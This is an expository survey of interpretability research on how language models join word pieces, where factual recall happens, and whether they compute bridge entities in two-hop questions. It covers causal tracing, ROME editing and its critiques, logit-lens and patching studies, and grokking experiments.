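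Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, used activation patching to study how the model combines the pieces of a word. They took English words that Llama2-7B normally reads as one token and split each into two. The target was the vector for the unsplit word, and they measured success by its cosine similarity to the vector at the last piece, with both taken near the end of the network. A similarity of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. The model's predictions also matched more often when similarity was higher. In the fifth of splits with the highest similarity, the most likely next token was the same as for the intact word 78 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent in the fifth with the lowest.

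The model handles some ways of splitting a word far better than others. After "ad" + "vanced", it predicts continuations such as "technology", as it does after the normal token "advanced". But after "advance" + "d", it predicts "raft", apparently because it treats the final "d" as the start of a new word.

To separate the role of attention from that of the MLP, Busigin and Pinter used pairs of words that share a piece. "Po" + "or" gives a good representation of "poor" (0.91), while "err" + "or" gives a bad one of "error" (0.48). The last piece is the same, so any difference at that position must come from what attention copies from the first piece. They patched the attention output of layer 1 (the second layer, counting from zero) from "poor" into the run on "error". Across 6,409 such pairs, this patch moved the result 53 per cent of the way towards the other word. Patching at any earlier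 point had no effect. The same patch had only about an eighth of the effect on ordinary two-word phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat", so the effect isn't just a general consequence of disturbing an early layer.

In the other set of pairs, both words began with the same piece, as in "fo" + "lder" and "fo" + "od". Here, patching the attention output closed only 1 per cent of the gap, while patching the same layer's MLP output closed 53 per cent. Attention therefore brings over a signal about the earlier piece, and the MLP combines it with the piece at its own position. Three attention heads account for most of that signal. The signal points only very slightly in the direction of the whole word, so the heads don't seem to copy a finished word.

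Busigin and Pinter also argue that the MLP doesn't look up a stored entry for each word. When they multiplied its output by factors from 0 to 4, the quality of the representation changed smoothly, rising up to the normal strength and then declining. But scaling the output doesn't test how the MLP produced it, because a vector from a lookup table would probably also have a gradual effect when scaled gradually. To test that, they would need to vary the MLP's input.

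Longer words take more layers, though not in proportion to their length. The representation was 80 per cent of the way to its target by layer 2 for words in two pieces and by layer 6 for words in six. The pieces in between relay information. When the researchers corrupted all of them at layer 2, the similarity fell by 9 per cent for words in three pieces and by 21 per cent for words in five.

The same two steps appeared in all 12 models Busigin and Pinter tested, from eight families. The number of layers needed varied with how a model represents the order of tokens. Models that build relative distance into attention by rotating the query and key vectors, as Llama does, needed one to five layers. Models that learn a vector for each absolute position, as GPT-2 does, needed five to ten, and a model with a third scheme fell in between. Busigin and Pinter suggest that a head can find the previous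 token more easily if it has direct access to relative distance, but they haven't tested this.

The main weakness is that every test word also exists as a single token. Rare names and technical terms don't, and they are where a model most needs to join pieces before it can recall anything about them. The experiments are strong evidence that models recognize words early and in ordered steps, with different roles for attention and MLPs, but it is an open question whether they process unfamiliar names the same way.

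### Whether later layers compute anything new

If recognition takes only a few layers, a large model has dozens left. Layer-skipping experiments by Csordás and colleagues on Llama 3.1 70B suggest that layers in the second half have little influence on one another. The researchers also measured how much each layer adds by dividing the length of its output vector by the length of the residual stream it enters. Some decline with depth is expected, because the stream grows as layers add to it. But the ratio stayed fairly steady through the first half, dropped sharply around the middle, and rose again in the last few layers.

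For much of the first half, layers tended to write vectors that partly cancelled what was already in the stream, but at about the same depth, near the midpoint, they switched to mostly strengthening it. The logit lens's predictions also started to approach the model's final prediction around the midpoint. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half refines a prediction rather than building new features. They acknowledge that the directions of the updates are hard to interpret if features overlap, and that a layer can write something new while also strengthening or erasing something old, which would hide the new part.

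They then tested how far into the network each part of a problem affects the answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, they replaced the residual stream at one token and one layer with an average vector. On a simple arithmetic question, all the tokens mattered until about the middle of the network. If the model solved the steps in sequence, we would expect the tokens for later steps to matter in later layers than the others, but they did not. The results for a two-hop question were less clear, although the second half of the network again seemed to contribute little. Both results come from individual prompts, so they can't rule out sequential computation on other prompts.

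In their last test, the researchers trained linear maps to predict the residual stream of a deeper Qwen model from that of a shallower one. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth, as if the deeper model had spread the same computation over more layers. This doesn't prove that the deeper model does nothing more, because a new computation might change only a small part of the vector and barely increase the prediction error.

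A follow-up, *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025), examined whether training for reasoning changes a model's effective depth, the number of layers that do more than refine existing representations. It compared Qwen 2.5 models with versions trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes long chains of thought. The reasoning versions showed no significant increase, plausibly because they get their extra sequential steps by writing them out. Effective depth was greater in larger models but stayed about the same as a share of total layers, and it didn't increase on harder tasks.

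Curth and colleagues found some signs that larger models use more layers for longer family-relation problems. Their evidence was strongest in models trained under a less constrained regime. These models used more layers overall to integrate information. How a model was trained may therefore matter more than its size, and a null result for one group of models doesn't settle what transformers in general can learn.

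Gupta and colleagues found that the depth at which a prediction emerges varies from token to token. They used the tuned lens on four models, including Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, to record the earliest layer at which the eventual output token reached a given rank. Punctuation and function words, such as "the" and "of", reached it at earlier layers than nouns and verbs. In answers with several tokens, such as "New York City", the first token reached it much later than the others. Gupta and colleagues interpret this as a sign that choosing the answer takes more computation than completing it. Once "New" is in the text, "York" is easy to predict, so the depth at which later tokens emerge is weak evidence of how the model recalled the city.

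A patching experiment gave evidence that doesn't depend on the lens. Gupta and colleagues ran Pythia-6.9B on a sentiment question with the answers "positive" and "negative", and on a multiple-choice question with the options A to D. They copied the activation at the answer position from the sentiment run into the same layer of the multiple-choice run. The model still answered with one of the four letters when they patched an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they patched a later one. By that depth, the vector determined the kind of answer the model could give, and the remaining layers did not use the multiple-choice prompt to correct it.

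Several of these studies found a change somewhere around the middle, which is also where Lad and colleagues place the start of prediction ensembling.

### Why deletion can mislead

A small loss after deletion may mean that the layer contributed little or that other layers compensated for its absence, which is called self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) disabled attention layers in a language model that was recalling facts, and found that another layer changed its output and compensated for part of the loss. Some networks learn to cope with missing parts through dropout, a technique that randomly disables components during training, but the effect also occurred in models trained without dropout.

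McGrath and colleagues also found that late MLP layers lower the score of the token that the model currently favours. This alone could hide some of the damage from deleting a layer. Suppose that earlier layers give "Austin" a score of 6 and a late MLP subtracts a third of that score, leaving 4. If researchers delete a layer that contributed 3 of the 6 points, the MLP subtracts only 1, leaving 2. The final score falls by 2 points, although the deleted layer contributed 3.

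Deletion can also overstate a layer's importance. The collapse after deleting the first layer may partly reflect the abnormal input that zeros create for later layers, so it doesn't measure how much information the first layer adds. Lad and colleagues used zeros rather than average values so that their deletions would be comparable with their swaps.

Averaging over ordinary text can also hide a layer's importance, because much of any text is easy to predict. In the English Wikipedia text that Gupta and colleagues used, the ten most common tokens make up about a quarter of the total. If a layer were essential for one token in fifty and irrelevant to all others, deleting it would leave 98 per cent of predictions intact. The layer would look dispensable on average, even if the model could not infer Texas from Dallas without it.

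There is some evidence that removing layers harms performance more on harder tasks. Csordás and colleagues cite work by Gromov and colleagues, who removed half of a network's layers with little effect on its MMLU score, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but made it worse at mathematics. For this reason, Csordás and colleagues concentrated on maths problems and recorded the largest effect on any token instead of the average. Using the largest effect makes a rarely used layer easier to detect, but it also lets one unusual token determine the result.

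The experiments in this section are relevant to the claims that stages occupy separate ranges of layers, run in a fixed order and have their own components. They support an early stage of word recognition and a broad change near the middle layers, but they don't support sharp boundaries between stages or a strict order among neighbouring layers.

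## Recalling a single fact

After a language model has joined the pieces of a name, it can use what it has learned about the thing named. In the simplest case, a prompt gives a subject and a relation and leaves the attribute blank. For example, a good model continues "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". This takes one hop, so the model doesn't strictly need an intermediate answer, but most accounts of how models recall such facts include an intermediate state. The accounts differ on what that state contains and where the model turns it into the attribute.

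### Where the fact becomes available

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for this state in GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching that runs the model three times on the same prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown".

In the first run, the model predicts "Seattle" and the researchers save every activation. In the second, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, with a spread three times that of ordinary embeddings. The model can then no longer tell which landmark the prompt is about, and it usually gets the answer wrong. The third run has the same noise, but the researchers restore the clean vector at one token position and one layer. The effect of the vector at position *i* and layer *l* is

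effect(*i*, *l*) = *P*(Seattle, with noise and clean vector (*i*, *l*)) − *P*(Seattle, with noise).

A large effect means that this one vector carries much of what the noise destroyed.

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring only the layer 15 vector at the subject's last token ("Needle" in the example) recovered 8.7 of those points. Vectors in the last layers at the end of the prompt were also important, which is unsurprising because the prediction comes from there. At the subject's last token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention outputs. Attention mattered more than the MLPs at the end of the prompt.

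Meng and colleagues then checked whether the model needed the MLPs at the subject token. They again restored a clean vector at that token, but kept its MLP outputs frozen at their noisy values. Restoring a vector in the lowest layers now had little effect, while restoring one higher up worked almost as well as before. The middle MLPs therefore still have to process the name, even when its representation is clean. Freezing attention in the same way made no such difference.

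"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" proposes that middle MLPs recognise the subject and add memorised properties to the residual stream at the subject's last token, and that attention in higher layers then copies the result to the end of the prompt. It also conjectures that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact.

### Whether edits confirm the location

To test their proposal, Meng and colleagues changed the weights at the location they had found. Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats the second matrix *W* of an MLP as a memory that returns a value *v* for a key *k*. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME takes the key for "Space Needle", finds a value that makes the model answer "Paris", and replaces *W* with

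*W*′ = *W* + *Λ*(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ,

where *C* records which keys are common in ordinary text and *Λ* is a vector chosen so that *W*′*k* = *v*. This changes what the matrix returns for one key and disturbs the others as little as possible. In a test with 10,000 records, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8 per cent of the time. But ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reached 99.6 per cent, so success on the edited statement alone says little about where the original fact was.

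Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether edits work best at the layers where causal tracing finds the largest effect, as they should if tracing shows where a fact is stored. For each of 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completes correctly, they compared the tracing effect at a layer with the success of an edit at the same layer. The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 per cent.

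This is partly a ceiling effect. ROME's average score was above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for the tracing effect to explain. However, Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and several other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all of these, the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variation on average, and the tracing effect never explained more than a further 3.2 per cent.

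Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and only some do. If so, an edit to one layer can override what five or ten others contribute. Causal tracing therefore shows which activations carry information about the fact during a forward pass, but not necessarily which layers are best to edit. Hase and colleagues still accept its evidence that MLPs at the subject's last token play a role in recall.

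Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, extended the objection by searching for the best possible edit at a given location. In their example, the best edits at random locations could change a model's behaviour as effectively as retraining the whole model. They conclude that a successful edit is little or no evidence that the edited location encodes the behaviour.

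The main reply comes from Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*. They agree that causal tracing is a poor guide to editing, but attribute this to how it selects components. Causal tracing measures only a component's effect on the output, so it may favour components that format or extract an answer over those that look it up. Guo and colleagues searched directly for the lookup components in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. For facts about which sport an athlete plays, they trained probes at each layer and chose the MLPs in the layers where the sport rapidly became decodable.

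They then fine-tuned only those MLPs to give some athletes a false sport, and compared the result with edits to components picked by causal tracing, to random components and to the whole model. All the edits were trained on one form of prompt. Only the edits to the lookup MLPs carried over to a meaningful degree to multiple-choice questions about the same athletes, with accuracy more than 40 points above the alternatives. The researchers also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. This recovered up to 63 per cent of the overwritten facts after edits based on causal tracing, but only about 20 per cent after edits to the lookup MLPs.

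The advantage nearly vanished when Guo and colleagues changed the sport of a whole group, such as every basketball player, instead of a few chosen athletes. The reply also isn't evidence for causal tracing. It does show that location matters when the test is whether an edit still works after the question changes, which is harder than changing one answer. The comparison also partly answers Wang and Veitch's objection because it included random MLPs of the same total size, but Guo and colleagues didn't search for the best possible edit at each location.

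### From subject to attribute

Causal tracing finds where information is, but not how it gets to the answer. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, followed it through GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, using about 1,200 prompts per model that the model completed correctly. Their account of "Beats Music is owned by" has three steps:

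1. At "Music", the last token of the subject, early MLPs add many attributes of the company to the stream. This is called subject enrichment.
2. Attention carries information about the relation, "is owned by", to the last position.
3. Attention heads at the last position use the relation to extract "Apple" from the enriched subject.

The attributes added in the first step can't depend on the question. Because attention can't use later tokens, the vector at "Music" is the same whether the rest of the prompt is about the owner or the founder. The model may therefore retrieve attributes there that it doesn't need.

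Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens at the subject's last token to see what the enriched vector contains, and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man" in layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, these included "Marvel", "Ultron", "Avenger" and "Stark". The researchers counted a token as an attribute if it appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject and wasn't a common word. The share of attributes among the 50 tokens rose through the layers to nearly 50 per cent, compared with 4.1 per cent for the average of the subject's embeddings in GPT-2 XL.

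They then set the MLP outputs at this position to zero in ten consecutive layers. Zeroing them in the early layers reduced the share of attributes in layer 40 by about 88 per cent, while zeroing the attention outputs reduced it by less than 30 per cent. Early MLPs also help to join word pieces, so some of the reduction may come from failing to recognise the name rather than failing to recall facts about it.

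To examine the second and third steps, Geva and colleagues blocked attention from the last position to chosen earlier positions by setting the attention scores to minus infinity, which makes the softmax weights zero. Information can also reach the last position indirectly, through other tokens, so they blocked several layers at once, nine in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. Blocking the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60 per cent. Blocking the other tokens, which express the relation, lowered it by 35 to 45 per cent, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. Information about the relation still reached the last position first when the prompt put the relation before the subject.

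These results show that the model moves important information from the subject, but that information could be the attribute or just the subject's name. Geva and colleagues therefore applied the output matrix to what each attention layer added at the last position, and counted an extraction when the top token matched the model's final prediction. In GPT-2 XL, at least one attention layer performed an extraction for 68.2 per cent of prompts, compared with 31.3 per cent for MLP layers. Blocking attention to the subject reduced the rate for attention layers to 30.2 per cent, and blocking attention to the relation reduced it to 31.5 per cent. When the last position could attend only to itself and the subject's last token, the rate was 44.4 per cent.

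Extraction also depends on enrichment. When the heads received the subject's representation from an early layer instead of the current one, the extraction rate fell by up to half. If extraction required only the identity of the company in the prompt, an early representation should have worked nearly as well.

But the heads do more than copy a finished answer. Just before an extraction, the right attribute ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector, out of some 50,000 tokens. Geva and colleagues also found a head whose weights link the subject directly to the attribute for 30.2 per cent of extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3 per cent in GPT-J. They found these links even though their analysis used bare embeddings instead of the enriched vectors that heads normally read. So some of the recall seems to happen in attention, during extraction.

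### Adding up partial answers

In Geva and colleagues' account, the relation works like a query that picks one attribute from many. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, accepted subject enrichment but found that the process after it was less selective. They studied Pythia-2.8b on 106 handwritten prompts about ten relations, such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". They calculated each component's direct contribution to the score of every token, and split each attention head's contribution by the position the head had copied from.

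Some attention heads, called subject heads, draw almost entirely on the subject's tokens and promote the subject's attributes whether or not they are relevant to the question. For example, one head extracts "basketball" from "Michael Jordan" even when the question is which country he is from. Relation heads draw mostly on the relation, which here is the word "country", and promote many countries almost regardless of the subject. Patching the activity of the strongest relation heads did not reduce performance on average. Mixed heads draw on both the subject and the relation and add a contribution from each. MLPs at the last position mostly promote the whole class of possible answers, such as countries or sports.

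The right answer wins because it is in both groups. Italy is one of the things associated with the Colosseum, and it is also a country. The scores in this example are invented:

| Component | Italy | Rome | ruins | Spain | Greece |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject head | 3 | **4** | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Relation head | 2 | 0 | 0 | **3** | 2 |
| Mixed head | 2 | **3** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MLP | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | **3** |
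| Sum | **9** | 7 | 3 | 6 | 6 |

Italy gets the highest total, although no single component gives it the highest score. Rome scores highest in the subject head and the mixed head, Spain in the relation head and Greece in the MLP. Every component gives Italy at least 2 points, and softmax turns the totals into a probability of about 81 per cent for Italy and 11 per cent for Rome. Without the subject head, Italy would tie with Spain and Greece at 6. Without the relation head or the MLP, it would tie with Rome at 7.

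If models add up evidence in this way, near misses from both groups should also score highly, and they do in Pythia-2.8b. After the Colosseum prompt, "Italy" ranks first in the whole vocabulary, "Albania" second and "Rome" third. If the model had filtered the candidates strictly, it should have ranked "Albania" much lower because it isn't a plausible answer about the Colosseum, and "Rome" much lower because it isn't a country.

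The additive account may also explain why, in Geva and colleagues' results, attention layers still produced the right attribute on 30.2 per cent of prompts when attention to the subject was blocked. Some of these correct answers could come from relation heads that promote a popular answer, such as "football" for any athlete. They could also come from information about the subject that had moved to other tokens in earlier layers.

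Chughtai and colleagues speculate that training produces such a scheme because several shallow circuits are easier to learn than one long chain of steps. Errors by individual components matter little as long as the sum favours the right answer by a wide margin.

The evidence comes from a small dataset, mostly about clear-cut categories such as countries and sports. Chughtai and colleagues found the same types of head in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and other Pythia models. However, they call the boundaries between types somewhat arbitrary, and they didn't measure how much each mechanism matters. Measuring only direct contributions also misses indirect effects, so a head that seems only to add to the sum could be providing information that a later MLP needs.

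### Passing an argument to a function

*Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (Lv, Chen and Zhang, 2024) describes a more sequential process. On a prompt such as "The capital of France is", attention heads first copy "France" to the last position, as if passing an argument to a function. A later MLP then applies the function "get the capital" and shifts the residual stream towards "Paris". The intermediate state is the country's name rather than a collection of its attributes, and the model looks up the capital at the end of the prompt.

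The main experiments used GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, and 225 prompts made from 15 countries and 15 templates. With the logit lens at the last position, the country became visible in layer 9, and the capital overtook it in layer 10. Path patching, which replaces what one component sends to another, identified one head in each of these layers as the most important. The more these heads attended to the country's name, the more strongly their output pointed towards that name.

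To find out what the MLPs do, Lv and colleagues approximated each MLP's output as a weighted sum of the heads' outputs and the incoming stream, plus a fixed vector. In layer 9, most weights were negative, so the MLP partly cancels what most heads have written. The head that carries the country had the highest weight, 0.08. They interpret this as amplification, but it adds only 8 per cent to the head's signal.

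In layer 10, decoding the MLP's output with the logit lens gave neither the country nor the capital, but adding that output to the residual stream still moved the stream away from the country and towards the capital. Within the plane defined by the two tokens' output vectors, the fixed part of the MLP's output had a cosine similarity of 0.946 with the direction from country to capital. In two dimensions, though, about one random direction in ten would match at least that closely.

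A more serious problem is that the fixed vector is the same for every country in the regression. It can promote capitals in general over countries in general, but it can't pair France with Paris or Italy with Rome. One possible source of those pairings is the head in layer 9, which Lv and colleagues found can map countries to capitals itself, even from a country's bare embedding. On this reading, the MLP promotes a whole class of answers, like the MLPs in Chughtai and colleagues' account, and the head links each country to its capital.

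In both accounts, attention brings information about the subject to the last position, and MLPs there help to favour the right kind of answer. The accounts differ over how much of the lookup has already happened at the subject. Geva and colleagues' result with early representations is good evidence that enrichment matters in GPT-2 XL, which has four times as many layers as GPT-2 small. The function account may describe small models and very common facts better, although Lv and colleagues report that their mechanisms also generally hold in larger models, up to Llama-2 7B.

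*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) proves that a transformer can select the requested attribute in either of two ways. It can use an MLP, while attention simply averages over the prompt, or it can use one attention head for each relation and no MLP. Both are theoretical constructions and may not match what trained models do, but they show that theory alone can't settle which component does the selecting.

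### Tests on newer models

*Too Late to Recall* (2025) found Meng and colleagues' two sites in every language model it tested. Early MLP and attention layers mattered at the subject's tokens, and later ones mattered at the end of the prompt. In Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which also accept images, the same sites appeared when a picture rather than text identified the subject. Three LLaVA models, which add image input to an existing language model, did not use the early MLPs this way for recall, although their underlying language models did when given text. As the title suggests, when a model recognises a subject too late, the layers that could look up facts about it have already run.

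The claim that early MLPs do the enrichment has weaker support, because results differ between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) blocked either MLPs or attention in the early layers of models from several families. In most GPT models and in Llama 3.1 8B, blocking the MLPs did the most damage to recall. In Llama 3.2 3B and most Qwen models, recall depended mainly on early attention. Of two models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, the one built on Llama relied on early MLPs and the one built on Qwen relied on both early MLPs and early attention.

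This could mean that Qwen models store more facts in attention, as some heads in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J do. It could also mean that they depend more on early attention to join the pieces of names, which has to happen before recall. Blocking a whole component doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

Many descriptions of recall still assign the facts to MLPs. Beckmann and Queloz illustrate this with a single weight that connects a neuron for the Golden Gate Bridge to one for San Francisco, and *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) describes attention as routing information and MLPs as recalling facts. This account is a reasonable first approximation for the GPT and Llama models in which researchers have tested it most. It isn't yet established for transformers in general, and none of the models named in these tests has more than 14 billion parameters.

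Evidence from single-fact recall supports the pipeline view that a language model processes the subject before it extracts an attribute, with an intermediate state between the two steps. However, attention heads also store facts, which counts against a clean division between components. The model can also produce the right answer simply because that answer has the most support, which counts against a separate filtering stage.

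## Answering a two-hop question

A language model can complete a single fact with one lookup. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, it needs two, and the second needs the result of the first. The unstated entity that links the two facts, here Texas, is called the bridge entity. But a model may also have memorised the answer to the whole question, so a correct answer doesn't show that it computed the bridge entity.

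### Dallas, Texas and Austin

Lindsey and colleagues found both routes in their attribution graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku for this prompt. One goes from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin, and the other goes directly from Dallas to Austin.

The researchers tested the middle step by replacing the Texas features during the forward pass. The model's answer changed, even though the prompt still contained "Dallas". So the model had used its representation of Texas, and the direct route was too weak to keep the answer at "Austin" on its own.

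Suppose, for example, that the two-step route adds 4 points to the score of "Austin" and the direct route adds 2. If researchers replace Texas with another state, the 4 points go to that state's capital, which beats "Austin" by 4 to 2. If the two-step route added 2 points and the direct route added 4, the answer would remain "Austin" after the same replacement, even though the model had computed Texas.

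How much a model relies on each route probably varies by question. Many texts mention Dallas and Austin together, so a memorised link is likely here, and less likely between a small town and its state capital. One prompt can't show how often a model relies on the bridge entity. A later section describes swaps on similar prompts in newer Claude models. Before this experiment, other researchers had used thousands of questions to look for the two steps in open models.

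### Recall of the bridge entity

*Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) tested each hop separately in Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. It used 45,595 prompts of 52 types, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". Here the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder, and the answer is Lula.

To measure recall of the bridge entity, they applied the logit lens at the last token of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and took the log probability of the first token of the singer's name:

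recall(*l*) = log softmax(norm(*x*ₗ) · *U*)[Stevie],

where *x*ₗ is the residual stream after layer *l*, norm is the usual rescaling and *U* is the output matrix. They then replaced "Superstition" with "Thriller", a song by a different singer. If the model works out who the singer is, recall of Stevie Wonder should be higher with "Superstition", whereas by chance it would be higher half the time. At the best layer, it was higher for 71 per cent of prompts in the smallest model and 78 per cent in the largest. When the researchers changed the relation instead, for example to "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'", the figures were 63 and 76 per cent.

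The peak of 71 per cent was in the last layer. Recall there comes too late to influence the answer, because no later layer can use it. But the logit lens may have missed the singer in earlier layers.

For the second hop, Yang and colleagues nudged the vector at the same position in the direction that most increased recall of Stevie Wonder. They then checked whether the model's output became more like its output for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". They compared the two outputs instead of checking for the right answer so that they could include cases where the model got the mother's name wrong. The outputs became more alike for at most 64, 65 and 61 per cent of prompts in the three models, against 50 per cent by chance. The evidence for the second hop was weaker than for the first, and it didn't grow with model size.

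Both tests succeeded together for up to 46 per cent of prompts in the smallest model. Yang and colleagues compare this with a baseline of 25 per cent, but that baseline is low. Even if the successes were unrelated, multiplying the tests' separate success rates (0.71 × 0.64) shows that they would coincide for about 45 per cent of prompts. The result is therefore little evidence that the hops form a chain. Both tests also count only the direction of a change, so even a tiny increase counts as a success.

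The averages combine very different results for different types of question. For prompts that asked for the national anthem of the country led by a named president, both tests succeeded in 66 to 82 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the type of replacement. The researchers report strong evidence of two-hop reasoning for up to 23 per cent of types. They say in the introduction that the success rate for these types was more than 80 per cent, but their threshold for both hops together was 64 per cent.

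### Running late results through earlier layers

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) used Patchscopes to look for the bridge entity in forms the logit lens can't decode. They tested six Llama and Pythia models on questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. For each model, they compared questions it answered correctly with questions it got wrong despite answering each hop correctly on its own.

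The researchers took the vector at the last token of "Imagine" and inserted it into a second prompt, which described Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung and ended with a placeholder. If the model went on to describe John Lennon, they counted the bridge entity as present. They found the bridge entity for 41 to 78 per cent of questions, depending on the model and on whether it had answered correctly. When models with 32 to 40 layers answered correctly, they first represented the bridge entity at layers 5 to 9 on average, and the answer first appeared at the last token of the original prompt at layers 13 to 17. In Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers, the averages were layers 27 and 31.

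Biran and colleagues conclude that early layers identify Lennon at "Imagine", attention in middle layers carries information about him to the end of the prompt, and later layers find his spouse. The evidence fits this order, but it is less clear what information attention carries. In three of the six models, Yoko Ono became decodable at the last token earlier, on average, than John Lennon did. If those models copied Lennon's name there and then looked up his spouse, we would expect Lennon to become decodable first. They might instead copy attributes of Lennon that earlier layers had added at "Imagine", as in Geva and colleagues' account of subject enrichment. However, the averages come from partly different questions, so they can't show which explanation is right.

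The title *Hopping Too Late* refers to a possible cause of failure, the depth limit described earlier: a model may identify Lennon only after the layers that store the fact about his spouse. Biran and colleagues tested this with back-patching:

1. Run the model on the question and save the vector at one token in a later layer, such as layer 20.
2. Run the same question again as far as an earlier layer, such as layer 8.
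3. Replace the vector at the same token with the saved one.
4. Let the remaining layers continue from there, and check the answer.

Layers 9 to 20 then process that position a second time, using their first output as input. This adds no facts and doesn't change the model's weights.

Back-patching produced the right answer for 32 to 66 per cent of the questions that the models had got wrong despite having both facts stored. The highest figure was for Pythia 6.9B, when the patch was at "Imagine". For Llama 3 70B, the figure was 57 or 58 per cent, depending on which token was patched. In Llama 2 13B, patches at the last token worked best when they moved a vector from an upper layer to a low one, as one would expect if the upper layers lacked the fact.

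However, a question counted as recovered if any pair of layers gave the right answer. A 32-layer model has 496 possible pairs, so some recoveries may be due to chance. Back-patching vectors from unrelated questions would show how many are. Biran and colleagues don't recommend the method for practical use, because only some patches work and nobody knows in advance which ones.

More direct evidence about timing is weak. In four of the six models, the bridge entity appeared on average 0.2 to 3 layers later for questions the model answered incorrectly than for those it answered correctly. In the other two, it appeared slightly earlier. Back-patching shows that extra processing can correct many failed answers, but lateness may not be the only reason they failed.

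### Learning to combine facts

It is hard to find out why a model can't combine two facts if nobody knows how it learned them. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) therefore trained small eight-layer transformers on an invented world of 2,000 entities with 20 facts each, or 40,000 facts in total. In the notation of the Dallas example, a single fact is "Dallas, state → Texas" and a two-hop question is "Dallas, state, capital → ?", but all names and relations are arbitrary tokens.

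The training data included every individual fact and many two-hop questions with their answers, but 5 per cent of the facts never appeared in any two-hop training question. The researchers could therefore test the model separately on new combinations of facts it had seen in other two-hop questions and on combinations of facts it had only seen alone.

After about 14,000 training steps, the model had learned the training data almost perfectly, but it answered at most 9.2 per cent of new questions built from the familiar facts. After roughly 50 times as many steps, it answered nearly all of them. Researchers call such delayed generalisation grokking. On questions built from the other facts, accuracy stayed at zero even after 2 million steps, although the model could recall each fact individually.

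Wang and colleagues used the logit lens and activation patching to trace how the trained model answered. By layer 5, the model represented the bridge entity at the token for the first relation ("state"). Later layers combined this with the second relation ("capital") and produced the answer at the last token. They repeated the measurements at different points in training. Before grokking, the logit lens already showed the bridge entity in layer 5, but changing that vector had little effect on the answer, so the model was probably answering from memorised combinations instead.

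The researchers explain the change by the number of facts that each solution has to store. In one setting, a model that memorised all 273,600 two-hop training questions along with the 40,000 single facts would have to store nearly 314,000 items. The two-step solution needs at most two copies of the single facts, one in the lower layers for the first hop and one in the upper layers for the second. Training includes weight decay, which penalises large weights and so favours the solution that stores fewer facts. Consistent with this explanation, the model generalised sooner when there were more two-hop questions per fact and when the researchers increased the weight decay.

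The need for a second copy also explains the failures. Nothing in training led the upper layers to store a fact that was never used as a second hop. When a test question required such a fact for its second hop, the model found the bridge entity but couldn't look up the answer.

A comparison task supports this explanation. Wang and colleagues trained models to compare an attribute of two entities, such as their ages. This also requires two facts, but neither lookup depends on the other, and the models performed both in the lower layers. They did generalise to facts they had never seen in a comparison. So the difficulty comes from having to do one lookup after another, not from using two facts.

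### Shortcuts and how to exclude them

A pretrained model can reach the right answer through a shortcut that bypasses the bridge entity. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The year is 1984 and the answer is the United States. A model could get this right because the actress and the country often appear in the same texts, or because the United States is a good guess for any question about a host country.

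Biran and colleagues removed questions that a model still answered correctly without the name of the song or without the word "performer". This excludes popular guesses and some direct associations. Yang and colleagues went further and excluded every question whose subject and answer occurred in the same document, in a collection of about 4.8 billion documents. The collection stands in for training data, which is secret for most models. They also checked their main result against Google searches. They tested models on the remaining 7,232 questions, scoring only those for which a model knew both facts and removing cases where it guessed or wrote out the intermediate answer.

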